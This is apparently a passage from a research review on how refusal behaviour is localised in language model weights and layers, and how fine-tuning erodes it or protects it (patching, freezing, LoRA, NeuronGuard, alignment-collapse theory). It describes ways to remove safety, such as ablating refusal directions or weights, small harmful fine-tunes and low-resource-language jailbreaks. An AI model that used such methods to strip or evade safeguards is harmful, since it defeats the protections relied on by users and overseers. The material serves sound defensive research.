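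LoRA prevented most of the early damage, but its protection weakened with more data. Guo and colleagues think it limits the movement of weights along the sensitive directions near the output. LoRA also caused much less general damage, leaving the same Llama model at 65.3 per cent on MMLU, so it may have changed the model less everywhere. But Li and Kim found that LoRA led to more harmful answers than full fine-tuning did in Llama 2. The learning rate and number of training steps probably matter as much as the restriction to low rank.

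### The final-layer patch

To connect sensitivity with behaviour, Guo and colleagues tracked the Llama model's prediction of the first answer token across layers. After each layer, they used a method called the logit lens, which converts the residual stream into token scores as if that layer were the last. They then calculated a margin by subtracting the highest score of any compliance token from the highest score of any refusal token. A positive margin means the model leans towards refusing.

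In the safety-trained model, the margin became positive near the end of the network. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher, and the margin never became positive. Fine-tuning had apparently left the refusal signal in place and strengthened the compliance signal. The method detects late signals better than early ones, because middle layers may hold information in a form that the final conversion can't decode.

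They next took the residual stream of the safety-trained model after a given layer and copied it into the fine-tuned model. The effect of a patch is

effect = (margin after patching − fine-tuned margin) / (safety-trained margin − fine-tuned margin)

so 0 means no change and 1 means full recovery. The effect grew with depth, and patching the final layer restored 96.9 per cent of the margin. Copying in the other direction made the safety-trained model's margin negative. Guo and colleagues conclude that the final layer's computation is the main cause of the change.

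The 96.9 per cent does not support that conclusion. The residual stream after the last layer contains the output of every earlier layer, and only a normalisation step and the conversion into token scores follow it. Replacing the whole stream at that point would therefore restore nearly all of the margin wherever the damage had occurred, even in layer 0. The missing 3.1 per cent comes from changes to the normalisation and conversion steps.

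A model with three layers shows how to get more information from the same experiment. Suppose that each layer adds a fixed amount to the refusal margin, and fine-tuning changes these amounts:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added by the safety-trained model | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Added by the fine-tuned model | 1 | −4 | −1 |
| Final margin after patching this layer | −4 | 4 | 6 |
| Effect of the patch | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
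| Increase over the previous layer | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The safety-trained model has a margin of 6, and the fine-tuned model has a margin of −4. Patching after layer 2 gives a margin of 4, which is 1 + 4 from the safety-trained model's first two layers and −1 from the fine-tuned layer 3. Patching after layer 3 has the largest effect, but layer 3 itself accounts for only a fifth of the damage. The increase in effect from one layer to the next shows where the change is, and here that increase is largest at layer 2.

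If most of the increase in Guo and colleagues' experiment came at the last step, that would be evidence for the final layer's role. But the design favours late layers, because the researchers replaced the residual stream at only one position. When they patched a middle layer, later attention layers could still use the fine-tuned model's vectors for every token of the request. Those vectors could reintroduce the damage, so a patch at one position might not work well until few attention layers remained after it.

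### Patching every position

Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the residual stream at every token of the request, and at every token of the answer as the model wrote it. They also counted refusals instead of measuring the first token's margin. Their damaged models were trained on up to 100 harmful examples.

In Llama-3.1-8B, restoring the original state after layer 12 produced refusals to at most 5 per cent of harmful requests. Restoring it after layer 15 raised the rate to between 77 and 91 per cent, and after layer 18 to between 90 and 93 per cent, with little further increase at later layers. Nearly all of the increase came between layers 12 and 15, just before the middle of the network. Copying in the state from an unrelated harmless request had almost no effect, so merely disturbing the model doesn't explain the refusals.

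Fine-tuning had also changed the layers above 15, but given the right input, they could still produce a refusal. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the damage is mainly in the final layer.

However, the studies tested different kinds of damage. Lee and colleagues used harmful examples and LoRA updates to the attention layers, while Guo and colleagues used harmless examples and updated all the weights, including the MLP matrices where they found the increase in sharpness. Harmless data might break refusals at a different depth. Applying the patch at every position to Guo and colleagues' models would show whether it does.

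The depth at which refusals returned also varied between models. It was close to half the total depth in Tulu 3 8B and the two OLMo 2 models, about 65 per cent in Qwen2.5-14B and about 81 per cent in Yi-1.5-9B. Lee and colleagues tested only eight layers per model in this comparison, so each figure could be off by several layers, but not by enough to make them all the same.

The location of the transition also depended on which layers the fine-tuning could change. When Lee and colleagues froze layers 0 to 17 of Llama-3.1-8B and repeated the training, the model still lost its refusals, but only a patch at layer 27 or 28 restored them. When they froze only layers 0 to 5, the transition stayed at layer 15. A patching experiment therefore locates the damage done by a particular training run. Refusal seems to depend on a sequence of steps at many depths, and training can interrupt it at more than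 one of them.

### Recovery with ten safety examples

Guo and colleagues also infer that the damage is near the output from how easily refusals can be restored. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0. After fine-tuning on 5,000, 50 safety examples were enough. Starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced the rate without further training, from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent in the Llama model with 256 safety examples and from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in the one with 10,000. The researchers reason that such small interventions can't teach a model what is harmful, so the fine-tuned model must have retained that knowledge.

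This seems right, but the knowledge may not come from safety training, since the Llama 2 base model could also continue a refusal started for it. Showing that the ten examples reactivated something left over from safety training would require giving the same examples to a model without safety training and checking whether it was slower to learn to refuse.

Training on ten refusals might also make a model refuse too much. Guo and colleagues report scores on general knowledge and reading after recovery from 5,000 examples. Most changed little, but accuracy on the reading test BoolQ dropped by 10.6 percentage points in one Llama model and 13.0 in one Qwen model. They don't report how often the recovered models refused harmless requests. Quick recovery is therefore good evidence that the model can still recognise harmful content, but weaker evidence about which layer had failed.

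### Recognising a request and refusing it

A model that refuses a request for a bomb recipe has to represent the request as harmful and then turn that representation into a refusal. If these steps happen at different depths, studies that measure one will identify different layers from studies that measure the other.

Lee and colleagues tested whether a model still recognises harmful requests after fine-tuning has removed its refusals. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish harmful from harmless requests using the original model's activations, then applied it to the fine-tuned model. The classifier's score is the probability that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On models fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, it scored between 0.75 and 0.995 across six models and four depths. A classifier that used only the words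 of the requests scored about 0.84.

Most of this ability came from pretraining. Classifiers trained on three base models scored 0.907 to 0.944, and those trained on the aligned versions scored 0.946 to 0.976. Li, Yao and colleagues probably saw no gap in base models because cosine similarity compares whole vectors, and a difference along one direction out of thousands hardly affects it. Their safety layers may be where an aligned model amplifies a distinction already present in the base model.

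Comparisons that take harmful and harmless requests from different datasets may partly measure a difference in style. Word counts alone can distinguish AdvBench from Alpaca with a score of 0.992, so Lee and colleagues drew both kinds of request from one dataset.

The claim that recognition survives needs qualifying. The fine-tuned models still ranked most harmful requests above harmless ones, but the scores had shifted. With the original cut-off, the classifier's accuracy was 60 per cent or less in 49 of 72 cases, and in some it labelled practically every request harmless. If later layers apply a similarly fixed cut-off to the signal, they would not trigger a refusal even though the information was present. The damage would then lie between recognition and action rather than clearly in either.

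*How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) had already suggested such an intermediate step. Simple classifiers could identify malicious inputs from the early layers. When the researchers converted the middle layers' activations into words, those from aligned models had an emotional tone, while those from base models were neutral formatting words such as "answer". They concluded that alignment links the early recognition of malicious inputs to negative emotion, which later layers develop into a refusal.

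*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) measured recognition of harmful requests and refusal separately in a multilingual model. Harmful and harmless requests were furthest apart at layer 9, where their averages differed by 0.95 standard deviations. The change in the residual stream that accompanied a refusal grew from 2.2 units at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18. In every layer, this change was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction, with a cosine similarity no greater than 0.10. Residual stream vectors generally get longer with depth, so the growth exaggerates how late the refusal appears, but vector length doesn't affect the angle.

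*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found a similar separation in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, where the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions was 0.16. The researchers measured harmfulness at the user's instruction and refusal at the point where the model's response is determined, so the separation is by position in the text rather than by layer. Harmful and harmless requests were also much further apart than in the multilingual model, by about five standard deviations.

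This distinction explains much of the disagreement. The comparison of requests points to early-middle layers because it detects where an aligned model begins to treat malicious requests differently. The Fisher measurements point to the last layers because those weights act most directly on the words of the refusal. The sparse autoencoder results concern recognition, since they describe how a base model represents existing text. They come from deeper layers, perhaps because recognising an unsafe answer takes more processing than recognising an unsafe request.

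The layers that carry safety can differ between models even with the same kind of training and the same test. Lee and colleagues' patches restored refusals about halfway through the network in some models and four fifths of the way through in another. In the transplant experiments, the lower half of the network carried more refusals in one pair of models and the upper half in the other. Architecture may be part of the reason. Qi, Wu and colleagues found that the weights most important for safety were often in the middle layers of ordinary models. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many alternative MLPs, they were in the MLPs of the late layers. The multilingual model whose refusals were written in late layers was also a mixture-of-experts model.

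## Whether safety can be separated from capability

If safety and capability were fully separable, a developer could change either one without affecting the other. Safety training would make a model refuse harmful requests more often without making it worse at mathematics, and later training in mathematics would leave its refusals intact. The removal experiments on Llama 2 showed a weaker kind of separation, in which a finished model can lose most of its refusals but keep most of its other abilities. They do not show whether developers can add safety, strengthen it or move it to other weights with equally little effect on those abilities.

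### The alignment tax

Safety training often makes a model worse at other tasks. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax or safety tax, and *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the study of it back to Askell and colleagues in 2021. For reasoning ability, *SAVeR²* defines it as

tax = score before safety training − score after it

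or zero if the score did not fall.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the loss of capability as inevitable. It cites Lin and colleagues, who found that RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and general questions. The best remedy they tried was model merging, which combines the weights of different models, but a slight loss remained.

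The tax can be much larger in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, gave three such models, each with 32 billion weights, supervised safety training on 1,000 examples and updated all the weights. They compared two datasets. In DirectRefusal, every harmful question has the same short piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. The SafeChain examples contain long reasoning specific to the question. The table shows the results for one model, s1.1-32B, in per cent:

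| Stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 60.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain instead | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 30.8 |

Reasoning training more than tripled the model's share of harmful answers. DirectRefusal then almost eliminated them, but left the model worse at mathematics problems (AIME and MATH500) and difficult science questions (GPQA) than it had been before learning to reason.

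Some of the loss in capability may come from the form of the examples rather than from safety. A model trained on 1,000 identical short thoughts may also think too briefly about a mathematics problem. Training another copy on equally short answers to harmless questions would show how much this matters.

Results for the other two models suggest that safety gains don't always come with the same loss of capability. After training on SafeChain, a DeepSeek model lost only 1 percentage point on GPQA, while its harmful answers fell from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent. The third model, LIMO, lost 8 points on GPQA, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent. Huang and colleagues suspect that the DeepSeek model lost less because a larger DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain answers, so they resembled the smaller model's own.

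### Safety training with LoRA

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, including those that matter for reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* describes a method for reducing the damage by freezing the weights most important for reasoning during safety training. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, took a simpler approach, training on DirectRefusal again but using LoRA to restrict the rank of each update.

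In one 14-billion-weight model, full fine-tuning changed the weights along many directions, and the update's stable rank was between about 40 and 100 in most layers. If refusal needs only a few directions, most of these changes might interfere with reasoning without improving safety.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on three DeepSeek reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights. LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, and kept their performance in mathematics, science and programming close to the original level. Some scores fell slightly, such as the largest model's in programming, but the smallest model's scores improved.

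A rank-one update was enough, which for a matrix with 5,000 rows and 14,000 columns means training 19,000 numbers instead of 70 million. The researchers could restrict the training further, to one of the three matrices in each MLP layer (the up-projection, which helps compute the neurons' activations). In the 48-layer model, training only layers 17 to 32 worked better than training only layers 5 to 20 or 25 to 40. These ranges overlap, so the result doesn't identify a precise location, but it adds to the evidence that the middle of the network is a good place to add safety.

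Since both methods trained on the same refusals, most of the loss of capability in these models must have come from how full fine-tuning changed the weights rather than from learning to refuse. This is some of the best evidence that developers can add safety without losing much capability. But the tests covered only plainly harmful requests and reasoning problems. DirectRefusal contains no harmless requests, so the models may also have learned to refuse those.

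Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain the result with a simplified mathematical model. A linear model starts with the ideal weights for a base task, which represents reasoning, and then learns a new task, which represents safety. Each task depends on its own input directions, and its data contains only a little random noise in the other directions. With full fine-tuning, the model learns the new task perfectly, but training on this noise gradually reduces the weights for the base task to zero, so the model can no longer do that task.

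An update of limited rank can't change all these directions. The best one first covers the directions needed for the new task and then uses any remaining rank to cancel the strongest weights of the base task. If the rank is higher than necessary by Δ, the loss on the base task is at most about

C × Δ / d

where C is the loss of a model that always outputs zero and d is the stable rank of the base task's weights. With one unnecessary rank, this limit is 83 per cent of C if d is 1.2, but less than 1 per cent if d is 118.5. LoRA should therefore work best when safety needs few directions and the ability to be preserved uses many.

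The theory assumes that the two tasks use perpendicular directions, so it can't show that safety and reasoning are separable. It does show that a large loss of reasoning ability after safety fine-tuning is weak evidence against separability, because full fine-tuning can destroy an ability even when the new task doesn't need the same directions.

LoRA worked less well on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model without reasoning training, where it failed to give a good balance between safety and performance on three language tests. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suggest that following instructions uses fewer directions than reasoning does, which would fit their theory. But they didn't measure this, and the model was also much smaller than the others.

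### Carrying safety from one language to another

Safety training data is plentiful in English but scarce in many other languages, so a model may refuse a harmful request in English and answer it in Bengali. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, tried to correct this by calculating a small change to the weights, without any training.

Liang and colleagues first looked for MLP neurons whose activations differed strongly between harmful and harmless requests. Amplifying the neurons they found in English made models safer in other languages, but by varying amounts. The English neurons overlapped less with those for low-resource languages, in line with Zhao and colleagues' finding that safety neurons are specific to each language. Liang and colleagues therefore changed the weights feeding these neurons so that a harmful request in another language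 would activate them in the same way as in English.

Let each row of X be a layer's input for one harmful request in the other language, and let D be the difference between the desired and current activations of the safety neurons. Let each row of Y be the layer's input for a harmless request. The edit ΔW minimises

‖XΔW − D‖² + γ‖YΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

subject to a limit on its rank. The first term brings harmful requests closer to the English pattern, the second keeps harmless requests unchanged, and the third keeps the edit small. The constants γ and λ set the balance. This problem has an exact solution, so the method needs no gradual training.

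For example, a safety neuron might be in a layer with two inputs. A harmful request gives (1, 1), a harmless one gives (1, 0), and the neuron's activation needs to rise by 2 for the harmful request. Adding 2 to the second weight does this without affecting the harmless request. If the harmful request gave (1, 0.1) instead, the second weight would have to rise by 20, and the penalty on large edits would prevent much of the needed increase in activation. The method can therefore transfer safety only to the extent that the layer already distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

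Liang and colleagues tested each model on 313 harmful requests per language, using a classifier to identify unsafe answers. MGSM is a test of school mathematics in several languages, and M-MMLU a test of general knowledge. The table gives results before and after the edit for five of the seven models:

| Model | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, Japanese | Unsafe, Bengali | Unsafe, Hebrew | MGSM (%) | M-MMLU (%) |
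|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6 → 0 | 149 → 81 | 179 → 144 | 109 → 115 | 18.6 → 18.4 | 26.5 → 27.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 → 4 | 79 → 34 | 110 → 65 | 39 → 46 | 32.8 → 32.8 | 37.1 → 37.0 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 224 → 176 | 193 → 145 | 208 → 173 | 150 → 134 | 7.8 → 5.3 | 32.7 → 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61 → 14 | 81 → 15 | 157 → 112 | 100 → 41 | 31.0 → 30.9 | 47.2 → 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 → 3 | 39 → 9 | 98 → 60 | 48 → 24 | 32.0 → 31.6 | 49.4 → 49.2 |

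The edit made every model safer on average, usually with little loss of capability, but both Llama models became slightly less safe in Hebrew. After the edit, six of the seven models were still far less safe in Bengali than in English, and the smallest, Qwen2-0.5B, was about equally unsafe in both. Qwen2-0.5B also lost about a third of its already low score in mathematics. Llama-3.2-1B's general knowledge score was close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so that test could hardly have detected any damage.

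A conventional training method, MPO, made all the Qwen models safer than the edit did. Combining MPO with the edit gave the best average safety in all seven models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the combination reduced unsafe answers in Bengali to 11 and raised the mathematics score to 38.7 per cent, mostly because of MPO.

Two further experiments on Llama-3.2-1B suggest that the edited neurons don't serve safety alone. When Liang and colleagues left out the examples meant to protect general ability, the edit made the model just as safe, but its mathematics score fell from 18.6 to 11.0 per cent. Most of the protection for capability evidently came from this constraint on the edit rather than from the choice of neurons. When they used a trained classifier to choose different neurons, 14.9 per cent of answers were unsafe, compared with 17.5 per cent for their own selection and 28.3 per cent without an edit.

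Editing other parts of a model can also transfer safety. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) describes one method that transplants whole layers from a safer model and another that steers attention heads specific to a language. Both reportedly improved safety while preserving general performance or language quality. Edits to neurons, layers and heads have all worked, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety has only one location. Lemofouet and colleagues also warn that translated English tests miss harms specific to a culture, a limitation that applies to the machine-translated requests in the table.

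### Spreading safety to more neurons

If a few neurons already produce reliable refusals, the training loss is low, so further training changes the other neurons little. Safety could therefore become concentrated in those few, even if refusal doesn't require any particular neurons.

SafeNeuron (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to prevent this concentration. According to *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026), it identifies a model's safety-critical neurons and freezes them during DPO. Any further improvement in safety then has to come from other neurons, which may develop a second way to produce refusals.

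Gao and colleagues compared SafeNeuron with their own method, NeuronGuard, which goes further. It sets the most important safety neurons to zero during part of training and teaches the model to refuse without them. Every 200 steps, it searches for the safety neurons again, so that as safety spreads to new neurons, training switches those off too. The researchers fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion weights to classify the sentiment of film reviews, then measured how often each gave harmful answers after its safety neurons had been suppressed:

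| Model | Measure | No protection | SafeNeuron | NeuronGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Harmful answers | 89% | 22% | 4% |
| | Sentiment accuracy | 93% | 87% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 | Harmful answers | 83% | 21% | 2% |
| | Sentiment accuracy | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Falcon 3 | Harmful answers | 81% | 28% | 2% |
| | Sentiment accuracy | 94% | 88% | 93% |

Losing neurons nearly eliminated refusals in the unprotected models, but with SafeNeuron most refusals survived the same loss. SafeNeuron also lowered accuracy by 6 percentage points in each model, although these figures come from the developers of a competing method.

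The comparison probably favours NeuronGuard, because its training and the test both use linear classifiers to choose which neurons to switch off. Gao and colleagues therefore also tested it by removing neurons repeatedly, with a new search each time, and by using non-linear models to find neurons that the linear classifiers had missed. They report that NeuronGuard's protection held up in both cases.

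The neurons involved in safety also seem to change during training. When Gao and colleagues replaced the repeated searches for safety neurons with SafeNeuron's single search, the rate of harmful answers in Llama rose from 4 to 29 per cent. A list of safety neurons made before training may therefore be out of date by the end.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, obtained a similar result with directions in the activations instead of neurons. They found a direction whose removal stopped a model refusing, removed it from every layer, and trained the model to refuse again. They then looked for a new direction and repeated the process with all the earlier ones removed. The training kept the model's predictions on ordinary requests close to the original ones.

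The resulting models had several independent refusal directions, and prompts designed to prevent refusals couldn't suppress all of them. On average, the models gave harmful answers 1.6 per cent of the time across six kinds of such prompts, and still answered 88.5 per cent of harmless requests. Training about 5 per cent of the parameters with LoRA worked as well as full fine-tuning, so updating relatively few parameters can make refusal less dependent on any one direction.

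These results suggest that localisation depends largely on the training method. Common methods often produce models that rely on a few neurons or directions for refusal, but other methods can make the same models less reliant on them. NeuronGuard's loss of 1 to 3 points on the sentiment task suggests that spreading safety more widely doesn't necessarily reduce capability much.

Training for safety and for another task can still conflict. In many of NeuronGuard's training steps, the gradients for safety and sentiment had a negative dot product, so improving one would have made the other worse. NeuronGuard removes the conflicting part of one gradient. For example, if the task gradient is (1, 0) and the safety gradient is (−1, 2), their dot product is −1, and changing the task gradient to (0.8, 0.4) makes it zero. The model can then make progress on both objectives, but the shared weights limit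 which changes are possible.

### Dominant directions and what remains after subtraction

Wei and colleagues conclude that safety is separable from capability, while Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the two are entangled. Much of this disagreement arises because the two groups measured different things. A difference between models can't explain it, since both groups studied Llama-2-7B-chat.

Consider a model with three directions:

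| Function | Strength on harmful requests | Strength on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the request | 10 | 10 |
| Writing fluent text | 6 | 6 |
| Triggering a refusal | 1 | 0 |

The first two directions account for 136 of the 137 units of energy (squared strength) on harmful requests, so comparing the directions that hold 99 per cent of the energy would show complete overlap between harmful and ordinary requests. Removing the strongest direction would damage both refusals and ordinary answers. But subtracting everything that ordinary requests use leaves the third direction, and removing it stops refusals without affecting anything else.

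Ponkshe and colleagues found that the dominant directions of weight updates made both useful and harmful training more effective. Wei and colleagues removed the parts of the model that matter for safety, leaving out those that ordinary tasks also need. When they skipped that exclusion, the removals ruined the model's general ability too. In both studies, then, the strongest safety directions also serve capability.

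They still disagree about whether the small remainder counts as a safety subspace. Ponkshe and colleagues report finding no linear subspace that captures safety alone. Wei and colleagues' rank experiment comes close to a counterexample, since removing at most six ranks from each matrix eliminated most refusals with no measurable loss of accuracy. But Ponkshe and colleagues also expect a true safety subspace to contain most of the changes that affect safety, whether these come from alignment or from harmful training. The remainder may not meet this condition, because harmful training could stop refusals by changing how the model interprets a request, without changing the direction that triggers them. Wei and colleagues also found that freezing the safety weights gave little protection during later training, which again suggests that the remainder does not meet the condition.

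The LoRA results add to the case for a small separable part, because a low-rank update can add refusals while preserving reasoning. They don't show that later training would leave this update unchanged. A more direct test would subtract from a safety update the directions that mathematics training uses, then add only the remainder to a base model. If the model then refused harmful requests and was no worse at mathematics, safety would be separable in a stronger sense than either study has shown. If the remainder had little effect, that would support Ponkshe and colleagues. The experiment would have to start with an update that makes the model reliably safe, which their safety training did not.

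### Why refusing well needs capability

Even if a model's refusal direction were perfectly isolated, the model would still need to understand requests well enough to judge them and be able to write a suitable reply. Wei and colleagues suggest that removing the weights most important for safety stops refusals partly because the model can no longer write grammatical text. Consistent with this, Li and Kim found that removing the units most important for ordinary tasks also weakened Llama 2's refusals.

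Safety can therefore be separated from capability in only one direction. A model can stop refusing harmful requests and remain capable, but it needs general ability to recognise harmful requests and refuse only those. Without that ability, it could still refuse every request.

Differences between languages also suggest that safety depends on capability. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, a 2023 study found that translating harmful requests into poorly resourced languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79 per cent of the time, compared with less than 15 per cent for well-resourced languages. Another study found that models also followed instructions less reliably in poorly resourced languages. But poor understanding can't be the whole explanation. Liang and colleagues' edit made models safer in Bengali without improving their mathematics scores, so the models must already have understood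 enough of the requests to refuse more of them.

Losing capability can also make a model look safer than it is. Huang and colleagues asked a reasoning model for a Spanish swear word beginning with "f", and it eventually found one. After SafeChain training, the model still tried to answer but could no longer find the right word. If the request had been for dangerous technical information, the same kind of failure would have made the answer less harmful, even though the model had not learned to refuse. A fall in harmful answers is therefore better evidence that safety training worked if the model's other abilities are intact.

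How far safety can be separated from capability probably depends on what developers want the model to do. A stock refusal needs one decision and a few familiar words, so a small change to the weights may be enough to add or remove it. But OpenAI's newer training encourages helpful answers that leave out the dangerous details. Writing such an answer requires enough knowledge of the subject to identify those details, and the model has to apply that knowledge throughout the answer.

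## What further training reveals about where safety lies

If a model's refusals depended only on a fixed set of weights that ordinary tasks don't use, developers could preserve the refusals by freezing those weights during later training. Removal experiments can't test this, because they show which weights a model needs to refuse now, and later training might stop refusals by changing other weights.

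Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal signal is stronger than its compliance signal. For a harmful request, the refusal signal is a × b, where weight a detects the harm and weight b turns that detection into a refusal. Both weights are 1, and the compliance signal is 0.5. Setting b to zero stops refusals, so a removal experiment would identify b as a safety weight. But if b is frozen at 1, training the rest of the model on ordinary requests can still make it comply with the harmful one. Training might lower a to 0.4, which lowers the refusal signal to 0.4, or it might raise the compliance signal to 1.2 without changing anything on the path to refusal. Guo and colleagues found something like the second case in their fine-tuned Llama model.

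If freezing a region of the weights during further training preserves refusals, that region probably includes most of what they depend on. If refusals are lost anyway, the region may still matter, but the changes outside it need to be examined.

### Freezing the safety weights

Wei and colleagues ran this test on Llama-2-7B-chat. They froze the weights that their method ranked as most important for safety and trained the others on a few examples from Alpaca. The table shows the attack success rate afterwards:

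| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 9.6% | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 19.2% | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 28.8% | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 48.1% | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 67.3% | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Removing less than 3 per cent of the weights had been enough to stop most refusals. But freezing more than twenty times as many weights made almost no difference after training on 100 examples. Freezing helped substantially only when training used ten examples, and some of that benefit may have come from training fewer weights. Wei and colleagues don't report freezing random weights for comparison.

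They suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism. Even with two thirds of the weights frozen, over two billion could still change, which is plenty to form such pathways.

Another possibility is that they froze the wrong weights. Their score estimates the effect of deleting one weight from the finished model, which may not predict how much harm a small change to that weight would do during training. The selection also depends on the data. When Li, Su and colleagues applied the method to ten safety datasets, the selected sets of weights overlapped only partly.

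These explanations lead to different predictions. If the method chose the wrong weights, freezing a better set of the same size should work. If training can always change other weights instead, no set should work for long unless it includes nearly all of them. Lee and colleagues' experiments with frozen layers offer some support for both. After training on five harmful examples, freezing the lower layers worked far better than freezing the upper ones, but after 100 examples, freezing the lower layers failed too.

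### Refusals that return by another route

In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five instruction-tuned models, each with 3 to 14 billion weights, to suppress a refusal direction. This reduced the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90 to 6 per cent. They then fine-tuned all the weights on ordinary instruction data, and the refusal rate rose to 61 per cent.

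If refusals depended on the edited part of the weights, training should have had to reverse the edit to restore them. Training reversed only 0.4 per cent of the edit on average, so the restored refusals evidently relied on another mechanism. Glass and colleagues point out that this could be a circuit that already existed rather than a new one, and their measurements can't distinguish the two.

About one in a thousand training examples was a refusal, which directly encouraged the models to refuse again. With reinforcement learning on different data, the average refusal rate stayed at 7 per cent. Refusals therefore don't return automatically, but the supervised results show that the same network can produce one behaviour through several pathways. This makes the new-pathways explanation of the freezing experiment more plausible, although regaining refusals is a different process from losing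 them.

### Why random changes should miss a small region

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, propose that safety does depend on a small region, but that ordinary training curves into it. They measure safety as the average of log π(y | x), where x is a request and y an approved answer, and assume that the aligned model's probabilities already match the ideal ones. If later training changes the weights by a small amount Δθ, the fall in this average is approximately

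½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

where F is the Fisher matrix, which Guo and colleagues also used. The theory assumes that a small number of directions, d, have large eigenvalues, so that moving along them costs a lot of safety, and that moving along the others costs almost nothing.

In a model with n weights, about d/n of a random update's squared length lies in those d directions. With 1.7 billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, this is less than one millionth. For a random update of length η, the average fall in the safety measure is

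η² × (sum of the eigenvalues of F) / 2n

which is tiny when n is in the billions. If training on harmless data moved the weights at random, it should therefore hardly affect refusals. In practice it can eliminate most of them, as in Guo and colleagues' models after 100 examples, so the updates must have some systematic connection with safety.

In the simplest case, the training gradient would point partly into the sensitive directions from the start. The weights would then drift along those directions in proportion to the training time, t, and the loss of safety would grow as t² because it depends on the square of the drift. Springer and colleagues focus more on the case where the gradient initially avoids the sensitive directions.

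### How the training path can bend

Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, and let H be the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Training moves the weights with velocity −g. This movement changes the gradient at a rate of −Hg, so the velocity changes at a rate of Hg. After a short time t, the weights have moved by

θ(t) − θ(0) = −t g + ½ t² H g + smaller terms

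This is the usual formula for distance travelled under constant acceleration. If g has no component in the sensitive directions, the first term has no effect on safety. The second term can still affect safety, because Hg can have a component in those directions even when g does not. The drift in those directions then grows as t², and the loss of safety, which depends on the square of the drift, grows as t⁴.

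A model with two weights shows how this happens. Weight a has no effect on safety, but weight b has a large one. Both start at 0, and the fine-tuning loss is −a + ab. At first, only a change in a reduces this loss, so training raises a and leaves b alone. Once a is above zero, lowering b reduces the loss too. For short times, a is about t and b is about −½t². If the safety cost is 50b², the results are:

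| Training time | a | b | Safety cost | Typical fall in a refusal's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.005 | 0.00125 | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.08 | 0.32 | 27% |

Each doubling of the training time t makes b four times as large and the drop in safety 16 times as large. Someone who checked the model only at the first two points might reasonably conclude that training was harmless. Springer and colleagues suggest that this smooth t⁴ growth explains why safety seems to collapse suddenly.

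The formal result assumes the Alignment Instability Condition, which has three parts. The sensitivity must be concentrated in a few directions, the initial gradient must have almost no component in them, and Hg must have a sensitivity-weighted component of at least γ in them. This condition is meant to guarantee a loss of safety of at least about γ²t⁴/8 early in training.

The proof has a gap because it treats the cost as a quadratic function of the weight change, which leaves an error of up to a constant times t³. For small t, t³ is larger than t⁴, so this error could outweigh the term the proof is supposed to establish. The t⁴ rate may still be correct in the ideal case, where the initial movement has no effect on the approved answers. The cost is a KL divergence, which can't be negative, so in that case the t³ term must be zero. But the proof doesn't include this step, and its conditions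 require only that the gradient nearly avoids the sensitive directions.

The theory also doesn't directly explain Wei and colleagues' freezing experiment. The path bends into the sensitive region only if training can move the weights there, and frozen weights can't move. For freezing to fail, the region would have to change. Springer and colleagues argue that it does, because F depends on the current weights and the sensitive directions rotate as training continues. Safety could then be localised at every moment, but its location would shift during training, so a list of safety weights made beforehand would gradually become outdated. Gao and colleagues found something similar with neurons, where repeated searches protected a model much better than a single search.

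### Testing the theory on two small models

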